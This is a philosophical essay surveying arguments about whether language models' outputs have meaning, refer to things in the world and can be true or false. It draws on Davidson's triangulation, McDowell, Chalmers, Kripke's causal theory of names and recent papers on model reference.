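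Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. Millions of people wrote the training text intending to say true things, their intentions made the text largely true, and training on it produced a model that outputs largely true text. They think this history gives the network the aim of tracking the truth, much as children absorb that aim from the talk around them. But a scanner that copies an encyclopedia also produces largely true text because writers intended to say true things, and nobody thinks the scanner aims at truth. The model does much more than copy, so the comparison doesn't refute their argument, but it shows that their causal story needs a further step.

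Their argument is stronger when they warn against inferring from poor performance that a capacity is missing. Children have minds even though they give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend them. By the same reasoning, Claude's failure to withdraw one claim cleanly is weak evidence that it can't make claims. But their replies all concern capacities, and a person can have every capacity needed to be a judge without being one. The replies don't show that anyone has given a model the position in a practice that *Asymmetric Communication* requires.

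### A false sentence that nobody owns

In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau argues that debates about what models' words refer to do not address a further problem, which is that a model may refer successfully and still produce a falsehood. "The bridge is open" might be about the right bridge and still be false. Poibeau draws on Brandom to shift attention from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

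This move helps identify who should correct an error, but whether there is an error doesn't depend on who is accountable for it. If the company promised tomorrow to compensate every misled driver, it would become responsible for the sentence, but the sentence would be no more false than before. If the company went bankrupt and no one took over its promises, the sentence would still be false because the bridge would still be closed.

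*A Categorical Analysis* formalizes the distinction. It represents a proposition as the set *P* of possible worlds in which things are as the proposition describes. A user interprets the model's output as such a proposition, which is true if the actual world belongs to *P*. The paper defines hallucination separately, as output that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable sources. Suppose that the engineers have just closed the bridge and every reliable source still lists it as open. The output "The bridge is open" would be false but not a hallucination, while "The bridge is closed", produced with no evidence, would be true but a hallucination. These descriptions apply whether or not the model vouches for either sentence.

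One can therefore take a very low view of models and still call their outputs false. Giannakidou and Mari hold that ChatGPT can't lie or form even false beliefs, because it makes no judgements about what is true. Even if they are right, the driver can disagree with the sentence on her screen.

An inferentialist can accept that a sentence has content even when it commits nobody to anything. This might seem inconsistent with the view that the content of a claim consists in what it commits a speaker to. But inferential roles belong to sentences of English, which people have long used to commit themselves to things. "The bridge is open" keeps its role whoever or whatever produces it, so it is still incompatible with an order closing the bridge.

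## Whether content requires perception or a shared world

The role of "The bridge is open" in English reasoning doesn't by itself explain how the sentence is about an actual bridge. A person could learn which sentences support or exclude which others, and keep the ones she accepts consistent, without ever encountering a bridge. McDowell and Davidson both thought that having beliefs about the world takes more than this. McDowell thought it requires experience that gives the thinker reasons for her beliefs. Davidson held instead that the world causes our beliefs but doesn't give us reasons for them, and he later argued that a thinker also needs a second person who reacts to the same things.

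### McDowell's dilemma

Suppose the witness beside the bridge looks out of her window and comes to believe that the barrier is down. Many empiricists would say that her belief ultimately rests on sensations, such as red and white stripes in her visual field, that she has before applying any concepts to them. Sellars called this picture the Myth of the Given. According to *Triangular Normativity?* (Lynch 2017), McDowell and Davidson both accept the objection that justification is a logical relation, so it holds only between things that have content. The belief that a circle is red can justify the belief that it is coloured, but neither the circle nor a red sensation can justify anything.

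In a 1983 essay, Davidson concluded that sensations cause beliefs but don't justify them, and wrote that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". Light from the barrier causes the witness to believe that it is down, but only the belief's fit with her other beliefs justifies it. Consistency alone would be weak support, since a careful liar's story is consistent too. Davidson therefore argued that most of anybody's beliefs must be true. An interpreter of an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them, because otherwise he could not work out what their words mean. If most of the witness's beliefs are true, a belief that fits with them is likely to be true too.

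In *Mind and World*, McDowell compared the result of Davidson's account to "a frictionless spinning in a void". As Lynch explains, McDowell grants that Davidson may have an answer to someone who assumes we have beliefs and worries about whether they are justified, but he asks how they come to be beliefs about anything. Bare sensations come from the world but can't be reasons, and on Davidson's account only other beliefs can count for or against a belief.

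McDowell avoids the problem by arguing that experience already involves concepts and so can give us reasons for belief. When the witness looks out and her eyes don't mislead her, she sees that the barrier is down, which is both a fact and something she can judge to be true. Lynch points out that this requires the world to consist of facts, which have the same structure as thoughts, and not just of objects. Many readers, including Davidson, were puzzled by the idea that the world could justify a belief.

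McDowell uses the Müller-Lyer illusion to distinguish experiences from beliefs. Without this distinction, an experience with the content "the barrier is down" could seem to be just another belief caused by the barrier, and Davidson already allows that the world causes beliefs. In the illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, but one still looks longer to her.

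McDowell also thought that Davidson's argument that most of our beliefs are true gave the wrong kind of reassurance. According to Rorty, Davidson once suggested that an interpreter of a brain kept alive in a vat should take most of its beliefs to be true, and to be about its electronic surroundings. McDowell replied that this doesn't put us back in touch with the world, and makes us less sure what our beliefs are about. An interpreter could treat a language model limited to text in the same way, taking its "The bridge is open" as a true belief about what tends to follow questions about the bridge in writing. The model would then seldom be wrong, but its beliefs would be about text rather than bridges.

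McDowell revised his view in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), partly under pressure from the philosopher Charles Travis. He no longer held that an experience has the kind of content a sentence has. His example is a man who sees a bird and knows, without inference, that it is a cardinal. Someone who can't tell one kind of bird from another might have the same visual experience and know only that it is a bird, so the concept of a cardinal need not be part of the experience. The experience presents the bird in a form that the man could put into words, although he hasn't yet singled anything out to say. He still needs concepts to have such an experience, and it still entitles him to his belief. The revision clarifies how an experience differs from a belief, but makes it harder to say exactly what is conceptual about the experience.

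### Robinson, Friday and the banana

Lynch finds a gap in McDowell's argument. Even if the state of a bridge decides whether a belief about it is correct, it doesn't follow that the believer's relation to the bridge makes her state the sort of thing that can be correct. Davidson could accept the first claim and say that her state can be correct because of her dealings with other people, which he described in his account of triangulation.

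Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, illustrates the ambiguity problem with a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone all his life and says "banana" whenever there is a banana in front of him. He could be responding to the fruit, as an observer would naturally say, or to the pattern of light at his eyes, which the word follows more reliably. His ability to recognise a banana from near or far, or by its smell, doesn't settle the question, because we could list all the stimulations that prompt the word and say he is responding to whatever is on the list.

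Then Friday arrives. He also groups bananas together, and he notices that Robinson says the same thing each time one appears. The banana causes both men's reactions, while the light at Robinson's eyes doesn't cause Friday's. If we draw a line from each man towards what he is reacting to, the lines meet at the banana, and Davidson says the banana is what the word is about.

Friday's arrival also makes error possible. Suppose the men's reactions normally match, but one day Robinson says "banana" when he sees a yellow gourd and Friday doesn't. At least one of them has departed from their shared pattern, though the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Davidson wrote that consensus doesn't define truth but "creates the space for its application". He thought a creature has beliefs only if it understands that they may be false. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has made a mistake of a sort, but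 it can't think that it has. Davidson thought creatures must talk to each other, as well as react to each other, to get this understanding.

### Whether a second creature helps

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that the cause of a reaction is as ambiguous with two creatures as with one. His example is two people who exclaim at the same moment while watching the television news. The picture on the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the electron beam behind the screen, the signal that drove the beam, the events in the studio and the events abroad that the newsreader was describing. Any two reactions that share one cause share many, because that cause has causes of its own. Watching the pair night after night doesn't narrow the choice, since the whole chain of causes recurs.

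Ludwig thinks people interpret one another by relying on what they themselves find similar. Friday, for example, picks out bananas because they look alike to him. But this relies on facts about his own mind, whereas Davidson wanted the publicly observable facts about behaviour and surroundings to be enough. Friday also has to assume that the same things stand out for Robinson. He can safely assume this about another human being, but nothing in the nature of thought guarantees it for a creature with different senses.

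Ludwig also denies that a person needs other people to get the idea of error. A woman thinks she sees a man standing on a hillside, walks towards him for two minutes and finds a small withered tree. She knows that men don't turn into trees, so she has to conclude that she was wrong. Her earlier and later views of the hillside give her the two perspectives that Davidson thought only two people could provide.

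In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (2017), Claudine Verheggen, one of Davidson's main defenders, separates two problems that the word "ambiguity" covers. The distance problem is whether a creature is responding to something in the world or to its own sense organs. Davidson thinks that two lionesses watching each other while they stalk a gazelle are enough to settle that both are responding to something in the world. Verheggen doubts that this problem was ever serious. The aspect problem is which feature of the thing the creature is responding to. Someone who says "table" in front of a table might be responding to its shape, its colour or the wood, and lionesses have no way to settle a question like that.

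Verheggen argues that speakers settle what their words apply to by disagreeing and working the disagreement out. If one person calls a tree stump a table and another objects, neither can win just by insisting. They may decide together what condition something must meet to count as a table, but whether a particular object meets it is then not up to them. Someone who has always been alone has nobody to object, which brings back Wittgenstein's worry that whatever seems right to her will be right.

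In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (2020), Verheggen replies that Ludwig imagines an observer who watches one creature, then two, and asks whether the pair's behaviour contains something extra. Davidson asked how the speakers themselves could come to distinguish what is so from what seems so, and never promised that an outsider could work out meanings by watching behaviour in this way. We can describe how speakers come to make the distinction only by treating them as people who already talk and think. Verheggen accepts that this makes the account circular. It states a condition that speakers must meet, and doesn't explain meaning in terms of anything simpler.

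This answers the television example, which works only against someone who hopes to find the object of thought by tracing causes, but it is a weaker answer to the withered tree example. The woman on the hillside has to settle the matter by walking up and looking, not by insisting. Verheggen would say that she alone decides what counts as a tree, so she could always reinterpret her words to avoid the mistake. But two people could agree to reinterpret their words as well. If the tree can still make two people wrong, given what they meant, it is not obvious why it can't do the same for one person.

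Davidson wanted to explain what separates creatures with thoughts from creatures without them. Lynch objects that Davidson's explanation relies on speakers who intend their hearers to understand them in a certain way, and an intention is already a thought. Verheggen can accept this because she isn't trying to explain thought in terms that don't presuppose it. But it means we can't use triangulation to test whether a doubtful case, such as a language model, thinks.

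### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines a common argument that language models don't genuinely think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He rejects the claim that thought requires senses. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown and floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they couldn't touch. Avicenna thought this man would be sure of his own existence without being aware of his body. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs of any kind. It begins with arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

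Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that we should take it to be possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He finds that each reason for ruling it out applies only to some concepts. There is good evidence that some concepts, such as red, depend on the senses, and there are good arguments that others, such as water, depend on the thinker's surroundings, but neither extends to the concept of two. He calls his case a brisk overview, not a decisive argument.

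This "pure thinker" could have only abstract thoughts about its surroundings. It could suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that certain quantities obey certain laws. It could not fully grasp what red is, and it would lack the concept of Barack Obama. The possibility of such a thinker is less of a challenge to McDowell than it might seem, because his argument concerns thought about the world we learn about through experience, and he could allow that arithmetic is different. It conflicts more directly with Davidson's view. Verheggen complains that Ludwig imagines a solitary person who already speaks something like English, without explaining how that is possible. She could make the same complaint about imagining a solitary machine that already has the concept of a prime number.

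Chalmers then gives the pure thinker text to read and the ability to reply. This "thinker/talker" is his closest parallel to a language model, although he doesn't claim that any actual model thinks. The thinker/talker can learn about Obama from sentences about him, much as we learn about people from newspapers. Its position with red would be like that of Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has learned every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

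### Text as testimony

A police officer can learn that a bridge is closed from a witness's phone call, without ever having seen the bridge himself. He relies on her perception. A language model's training text contains millions of reports by people who had looked at things, so perhaps the model learns about the world secondhand in the same way.

Chalmers describes two ways words could inform a thinker/talker. If it receives the sentence "I am conscious", it can know at least that it has received those words. With enough input, it can notice patterns and work out what sort of world would produce them, as a physicist infers particles from tracks. It may also be able to learn that the speaker is conscious by trusting what the speaker says, depending on what testimony requires.

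Taking someone's word requires some sensitivity to who is speaking. If the officer learned that the caller was drunk or had moved away last year, he would not rely on her in the same way. Pretraining has no comparable step. It penalizes a failure to predict the next word equally in a forged closure notice and a genuine one, so the text shapes the network whether or not anyone should believe it. The network may still become sensitive to differences between sources. If the trained model is later given the road authority's notice and an anonymous comment that contradicts it, its answer may follow the notice and mention the conflict. The notice then functions much more like testimony than the training text did.

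Davidson would add that nobody can learn from testimony without first understanding it. The officer learned some of his words in the presence of things that he and his parents could both see. Verheggen doesn't require this for every word. A person can mean table by "table" without ever having discussed a table with anyone, provided that some of her other words acquired their meaning through triangulation. Some of a text-only model's words might meet this condition, because the model and its user have one kind of object in common, the text of their conversation. Either can point out that a word in the second line is misspelt, and both can go back to the line to check. However, the user sees letters while the model receives tokens, which is partly why earlier models miscounted the letters in ordinary words.

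If conversation about text is enough to give some of a model's words their meaning, Verheggen's allowance might extend to the rest. Montminy argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must already have done so. If a thinker must already have triangulated, pretraining can't give a model any thoughts, because nobody interacts with it during pretraining. On Montminy's view, a newly trained model might have thoughts before anyone had talked to it, if it would respond in the right way once somebody did.

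### Pictures, gauges and a file on two screens

In many current systems, software cuts a picture into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers and feeds the lists into the same network that processes words. Chalmers is puzzled by how such a system could grasp red in a way that a text-only system can't, though the idea seems natural to him. Both networks receive sequences of numbers, and a powerful text-only model might handle an image file written out as text just as well. He considers three possibilities: neither kind of system has sensory concepts, both do, or only the one with image inputs does because images play a different role in it. He leans tentatively towards the view that both can have them.

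Chalmers also cites evidence that images improve performance less than one might expect. The versions of GPT-4 with and without image input got similar scores on law exams and other standardised tests. Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colours in nearly the same pattern of similarities as models trained on images. These were early systems, but the results suggest that writing preserves a lot of what people see.

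Whether a model's claims can answer to the world depends less on the format of its input than on whether that input comes through somebody's report. A photograph of the lowered barrier depends on the barrier, whatever anyone in town believes or has written. This is still true if a program converts the photograph into text before the model receives it. It is also true of the digits that a strain gauge on the girder sends every minute. Those digits are text, but they aren't testimony, because no speaker chose them.

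The distance problem returns if a model's only source is a gauge, because we could take its output "The girder is overloaded" to concern either the girder or the gauge. If we add a camera that shows the girder sagging, two routes meet at the girder, much as the two lines meet at the banana. But we could still take the output to concern Montminy's list of stimulations, and neither the camera nor the gauge can disagree with the model in conversation. Someone who agrees with Davidson would say that the ambiguity remains until the model discusses the girder with an engineer.

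When a user and a model work on the same file, their situation is closer to what Davidson described. Suppose a programmer and a model are repairing a program that works out tolls for the bridge. The model outputs the sentence "Line 40 charges lorries twice." The programmer reads line 40 and disagrees. They run the program on a single lorry, and it charges £24 instead of £12. Both were responding to the same line and to each other's remarks about it, and the result didn't depend on those remarks. Verheggen thinks a solitary creature could never have this kind of disagreement.

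The file also lets us separate what the model is talking about from its input. Suppose the programmer corrects line 40 while the model is still working from a copy it received ten minutes ago. The model's output that line 40 charges lorries twice is now true if it is about the copy and false if it is about the file. The programmer treats it as false, and so does a system that reopens the file and withdraws the remark. If the model is talking about the file, that explains why it reopened it, whereas it is hard to see why an output about the old copy would require a new one. This doesn't prove that the model means the file, since a determined critic could reinterpret the new behaviour too.

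### Models that answer to analysts and data

*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (Sumpter, 2026) applies Davidson's ideas to the worry, as it arises in statistics, that beliefs are checked only against each other. It discusses models that analysts build by hand to describe data, not language models. Bayesian statisticians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and require them to be coherent, but Sumpter argues that coherence isn't enough. Coherent degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and so never commit anyone to a set of bets that is certain to lose.

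He uses football to explain why. Suppose an analyst estimates a team's chance of scoring with its next shot by dividing its goals so far by its shots so far. After two misses the estimate is 0/2, so the model rules out a goal from the third shot, and then the third shot goes in. Bayes' theorem gives the revised probability of a scoring rate θ after a goal as

P(θ | goal) = P(goal | θ) × P(θ) / P(goal).

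If the model gives a goal no chance, the formula requires division by zero when one is scored, so the analyst has to replace the model. She might instead treat every scoring rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives the third shot a 1/4 chance of scoring after two misses and the fourth a 2/5 chance after the goal. But the new model fixed these chances for every possible sequence of shots before anybody took one, and the goal only determined which of them applied. Sumpter concludes that Bayes' theorem describes relations within a system of beliefs, and that real learning happens when people check a whole model, find that it fails and build another.

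He illustrates this with a family. Joe goes to every match and writes down each shot in order. His daughter Jen follows the totals on her phone, and his wife Jane knows only that he says the team scores from one shot in ten. All three would put the chance of scoring from the next shot at about 0.1. Jen then goes through her father's records and finds that the chance is 0.0955 just after a goal and 0.1005 otherwise. The average is still 0.1, so agreement about the average would not have revealed the difference.

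Sumpter takes two further requirements from Davidson. Charity means treating other people as mostly right, as analysts do when they ask experts for estimates before collecting data. Triangulation means that others can recognise what a model is about and check it against a world they share. For example, Jane couldn't tell what Joe believed about football from a notebook of consistent calculations that never mentioned the game. Sumpter describes a model in serious use as "answerable to other analysts and to the data".

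He goes on to say that most models are correct, reversing the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. This seems too generous. Davidson's argument was about the whole of what a person believes, most of which is mundane, such as the belief that matches have two halves. It doesn't show that any particular model of goals is correct, and the one that ruled out a third-shot goal was wrong even though everybody could understand it. The example also shows that the data and the other analysts have different roles. Colleagues may help to decide what counts as a shot, but they don't determine whether it went in.

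### When an input is a reason

The goal gave the analyst a reason to abandon her first model, but it gave the model no reason for anything, because the model was a formula that she could keep or discard. So a learned system may take in data from the world, and people may judge it against that data, without the data giving the system itself a reason for anything.

Suppose a language model receives a camera picture of a bridge's lowered barrier and outputs "The bridge is closed". The picture caused the output, just as sunlight can cause a thermometer to read 30 degrees. For the picture to work as a reason, its effect on the output should depend on what it is evidence for. If the time stamp shows that the picture is from yesterday, the model should give it less weight. If the barrier belongs to the car park next door, the picture should make no difference. If somebody asks why the bridge is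 closed to traffic, the picture should support "The barrier is down" but not "The girder has cracked". Engineers can test this by changing the picture, the time stamp or the question, and a system that outputs "closed" whenever it receives red and white stripes will fail.

Passing would show that the input guides the system the way a reason would. McDowell would ask for more, because he thinks a thinker must be able to step back and ask whether an apparent reason is a real one. Davidson would ask whether the system has the idea of being wrong. Lynch doubts that any behaviour could show this. He imagines a woman who says "That's false" because she takes a statement to misrepresent the world, and a creature who says it of any statement he would not be inclined to make. If they are inclined to make the same statements, they will always say the same thing, although only the woman understands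 what error is.

Lynch's creature is easy to imagine if he only labels statements. But the woman also checks her views because she might be wrong, sometimes while she still feels sure. She opens the file again, for example, or walks up the hillside. A creature who only compares statements with his own inclinations has no reason to check an inclination he already has. To match her behaviour completely, he must check when she does and give up his view when she gives up hers. The more of her behaviour he matches, the harder it is to say what he lacks.

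## Whether models inherit reference from human speakers

A police officer who has only heard about a bridge from a witness on the telephone can still talk about that bridge, even if he couldn't recognise it and most of what he believes about it is wrong. Many philosophers think people refer to almost everything this way, by picking up a word from someone who already uses it and continuing to use it for the same thing. If a language model can also pick up words this way, its sentences might be about actual bridges even though it has never had any input from one.

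### How a name reaches its bearer

Externalism about reference is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker's mind. An older view was that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. John Searle explained the meaning of "Aristotle" by a weighted set of descriptions such as "the teacher of Alexander". In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke objected that people can talk about Einstein even if all they believe about him is that he invented the atomic bomb, which is false. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, describes someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and comes to think that Botticelli is a kind of pasta. That person can still correctly report that the others were talking about Botticelli.

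On Kripke's picture, somebody first gives a thing its name, as parents name a baby. Other people learn the name and pass it on, and each speaker uses it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. The name refers to the thing that was first given it, whatever later speakers believe about that thing.

Later speakers may all be wrong about the person they are naming. Kripke's example is the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Most people who have heard of Peano think he discovered the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name, but Richard Dedekind seems to have found them first. If "Peano" referred to whoever discovered the axioms, it would refer to Dedekind and the belief would be true. The belief is false because the chain of speakers who passed on the name leads back to Peano.

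A model's claims can answer to the world through a community's use of words. If a town calls its bridge Mill Bridge, the townspeople's use of the name determines which structure they are talking about, but not whether one of its girders has cracked.

Hilary Putnam extended the point to words for kinds of things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people used it for. Putnam also noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she says something false, because she defers to experts on which trees the word applies to.

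### What it takes to join the chain

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to a logic student called Luke, who first hears of Peano from a one-sentence article that says, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke texts the news to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's message is false. But it is still about Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about him fits Gödel instead. If ants happened to form the same words in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

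Suppose a language model trains on the same article and outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." A common argument holds that the model's words don't refer because it has only ever received strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that Luke's information about Peano was also just a string of symbols, and that Luke's use of the name referred to Peano because the string's history leads back to Peano, whether or not Luke knows it.

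This reply also bears on Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an extremely intelligent octopus. The octopus eavesdrops on people on land and learns to imitate their use of "coconut" without ever having seen one. Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch denies that this is a good test of reference. The octopus may know very little about coconuts, but Luke could refer to Peano while knowing very little about him.

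Luke's case doesn't yet show that a model's words refer, because Luke belongs to a linguistic community and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen regard whether a model belongs to one as the central question, and they don't claim to settle it. Perhaps a member must be able to draw the usual inferences, such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should meet this requirement more easily than most, since it involves only connections between words. Requiring members to intend their words to refer to whatever fits their beliefs would rule out Luke. A more plausible condition is an implicit intention to use words as one's community does, which a small child can have without being able to describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen say it is an open question whether a model can have such an intention.

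They end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he can refer to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world does not by itself prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so we readily credit him with the intentions that are in doubt for a model.

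Kripke required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from, because otherwise the reference can change. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark got it from other people, but he isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Getting a word from a community is therefore not enough to inherit its reference. Something must also keep the new use referring to the same thing as the old one.

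Koch assumes that language models have no mental states like ours, but argues that the names and many of the general terms they use still refer. He is concerned with what the words refer to, not with what a speaker means by them. Wheeler quotes him as saying that people keep their use of a name in line with earlier uses by intending to, whereas a language model does so because its developers designed it to use words as they are used in its training text. Pretraining does seem to discourage a model from using "Napoleon" as a name for an aardvark, since a network that kept predicting burrows and termites after "Napoleon invaded" would incur large penalties until its weights changed.

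Wheeler thinks this misdescribes training, because the texts supply only data about sequences of words. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, and what Kant meant wouldn't affect the count. Wheeler supports this with ChatGPT's explanations of how it works. These are weak evidence, since by ChatGPT's own account they repeat public documents and don't come from introspection. Another of the answers he prints describes ChatGPT's internal vector for "Botticelli" as a form of the causal chain, which supports Koch's view instead.

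The comparison with counting also leaves out too much. Counting how often Kant wrote "and" preserves almost nothing of how he used his words, but a trained network preserves enough to continue his sentences in ways that fit his usage. A process that operates on something simpler than meaningful words doesn't necessarily break the chain. For example, the names on a photocopy still refer, even though the photocopier responds only to light and dark patches.

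Wheeler thinks a model's outputs can be true or false, because its designers built it to give true answers and largely succeeded. He compares this to the automatic offers that his bank sends to "Samuel" at an email account he shares with his son, who is also called Samuel. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message is addressed to one of them because of the general intentions of the bank's programmers, staff and customers. By contrast, if a language model came into existence by accident, without training on anything people had written, its outputs would not be true or false.

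The designers' intentions may explain why the outputs count as language, but they don't explain how "Peano" is connected to Peano, whom the designers may never have heard of. In the bank's case, a form that one of the Samuels filled in makes the connection, and in the model's case the training text seems to make it, as Koch says. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a further difficulty. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if identical text had meaning only when it came from the second team's copy.

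### New sentences from old words

Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic from derivative reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her inscription has basic reference to the poet, and the same word in every printed copy of her book refers to him derivatively. A copier needs no beliefs or intentions to produce derivative reference. If a page from the book blows into a faulty photocopier that starts up by accident, the name on the new sheet still refers to Shakespeare. Some writers think of language models as a technology of this kind, like a library or a printing press. The obvious difficulty with this view is that models produce sentences nobody has written before.

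Lederman and Mahowald approach the question through *n*-gram models, which choose each word according to which words followed the previous *n* − 1 words in a collection of text. When *n* is 1,000, such a model copies out passages, which keep their original meaning. When *n* is 1, it draws single words at random, in proportion to their frequency. Each "Shakespeare" it produces still refers to the poet, because it is a copy of an inscription that did. But if it outputs "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have come together by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald hold that the string as a whole has no meaning. A model with *n* = 2 is closer to the borderline between meaningful and meaningless strings. If it outputs "Shakespeare wrote plays", it chose "wrote" because of "Shakespeare" and "plays" because of "wrote", but nothing connects "plays" directly with "Shakespeare".

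They then describe a program that replaces the names in a sentence with others. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The program preserves the structure of its input, so the new sentence inherits that structure as well as the meanings of the words. Grammatical structure isn't always enough, as they show with "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." They suggest that the output has to inherit intelligibility from the input. Modern language models nearly always produce intelligible text when they train on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if they trained on gibberish. If so, a sentence that no one has written, such as "Mill Bridge is open to lorries until Thursday", can have derivative meaning.

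Names that a model invents are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person truthfully under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and died when the Thermidorian Reaction overthrew it. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably no text in the training data uses it for him, so the model can't have copied the reference.

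They consider four groups of people whose attitudes might give the invented name its reference, and doubt each one. Human raters may not be necessary, since models that haven't trained on feedback could probably do the task. The creators may have built the model for some other purpose. The user may have had no intentions, if a random process generated the prompt. A reader's interpretation may not be enough, since a reader could make equally good sense of marks made by the wind. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view they associate with Davidson and Dennett, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that view some credence should therefore treat the invented name as some evidence that models have intentions.

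A less ambitious explanation is that the name gets its reference from a description. Kripke allowed that people can introduce names this way, as when an astronomer names whatever planet is disturbing the orbits of the others before anyone has seen it. The words describing Marion Starlight have derivative reference, so together they could pick out a man. But the description doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly. The famous pamphlet sounds more like the one by Sieyès, who outlived the Terror by decades, and much of the rest also fits Robespierre's ally Saint-Just. Researchers could restart the conversation many times from the same point and ask who Marion Starlight is. If the answer were always Robespierre, something in the model's state would seem to have tied the name to him. If it were sometimes Saint-Just, the name would have at most whatever reference the description gave it. Lederman and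 Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, but they assume without testing that it would succeed.

### Starting from language, not from minds

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod begins with theories of linguistic meaning, whereas many arguments about models begin with theories of thought and ask whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for being about something. Words belong to an existing language, and someone can use them meaningfully by relying on it. Grindrod applies Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes producers, who are acquainted with the bearer of a name and supply information about it, from consumers, who only use the name. The people who cross Mill Bridge are producers, and a cousin abroad who has heard them mention it is a consumer. A language model might also be a consumer. The other theory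 Grindrod applies is Ruth Millikan's, which explains the meaning of words by the functions they have acquired.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) develop a similar approach for systems that may not produce sentences. In their main example, Lucie applies for a mortgage and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a very poor score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit-worthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units each and the calculations that produced the score, but neither answers her question. The bank also tells her, more relevantly, that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. With other training data, the same network might have come to assess people's political affiliations.

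Cappelen and Dever argue that existing externalist theories were made to fit human beings, and that we should remove the parts that apply only to people. They use a version of Kripke's theory to explain how a system's output can express "high risk". For names, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote an object that is the dominant source of some body of information it received in training. Denoting both Lucie and high risk isn't enough to represent Lucie as a high risk. Cappelen and Dever explain this further step, predication, by the system's function.

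It can also be hard to say which standard a system has inherited, as SmartCredit shows. Its training rewarded agreement with the assessors, so its score for Lucie might concern her credit-worthiness or what an assessor would have said about her. An externalist can reply that the assessors' scores were about borrowers and that SmartCredit inherits this. Lucie's 550 would then be wrong if she was a good risk, even if every assessor would have agreed with it. But the causal history includes both the borrowers and the assessors, so calling one of them the dominant source requires a further reason. Ludwig's example of two television viewers raised the same problem for triangulation.

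### Whether missing intentions leave the text meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but think it doesn't help language models. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if certain intentions and other attitudes lie behind its use.
2. Language models don't have those attitudes.

They conclude that a model's outputs literally mean nothing.

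Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for (1) starts with ambiguity. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window", believing she has seen an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention must settle what "bat" meant. Intentions also settle which group a "tall" person is being compared with, and whether "boot" means footwear or part of a car. They then extend the argument to all expressions. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes are needed to connect any expression with the conventions of English.

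They give two replies to the claim that a model can simply defer to its community. First, deferring itself takes an intention, as Kripke's aardvark example shows. Second, a general intention to speak as the community does would not settle which kind of bat the speaker meant. They don't require the speaker to think about any of this explicitly. Lucy, a student who is their version of Luke, defers because reading about Peano gave her a concept of him, and that concept now explains her use of his name.

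The examples about bats show that an intention can determine which of a word's existing meanings applies, but not that every sentence needs an intention from whatever produces it. A computer at a railway station joins recorded phrases to announce, "The 8:15 is running nine minutes late." The computer has no intentions, and nobody intended to say that sentence about that train. But the announcement is in English, and it is false if the train is on time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could point to the intentions of the people who set up the system. That would save (1), but chatbots also have developers who set them up to answer in English.

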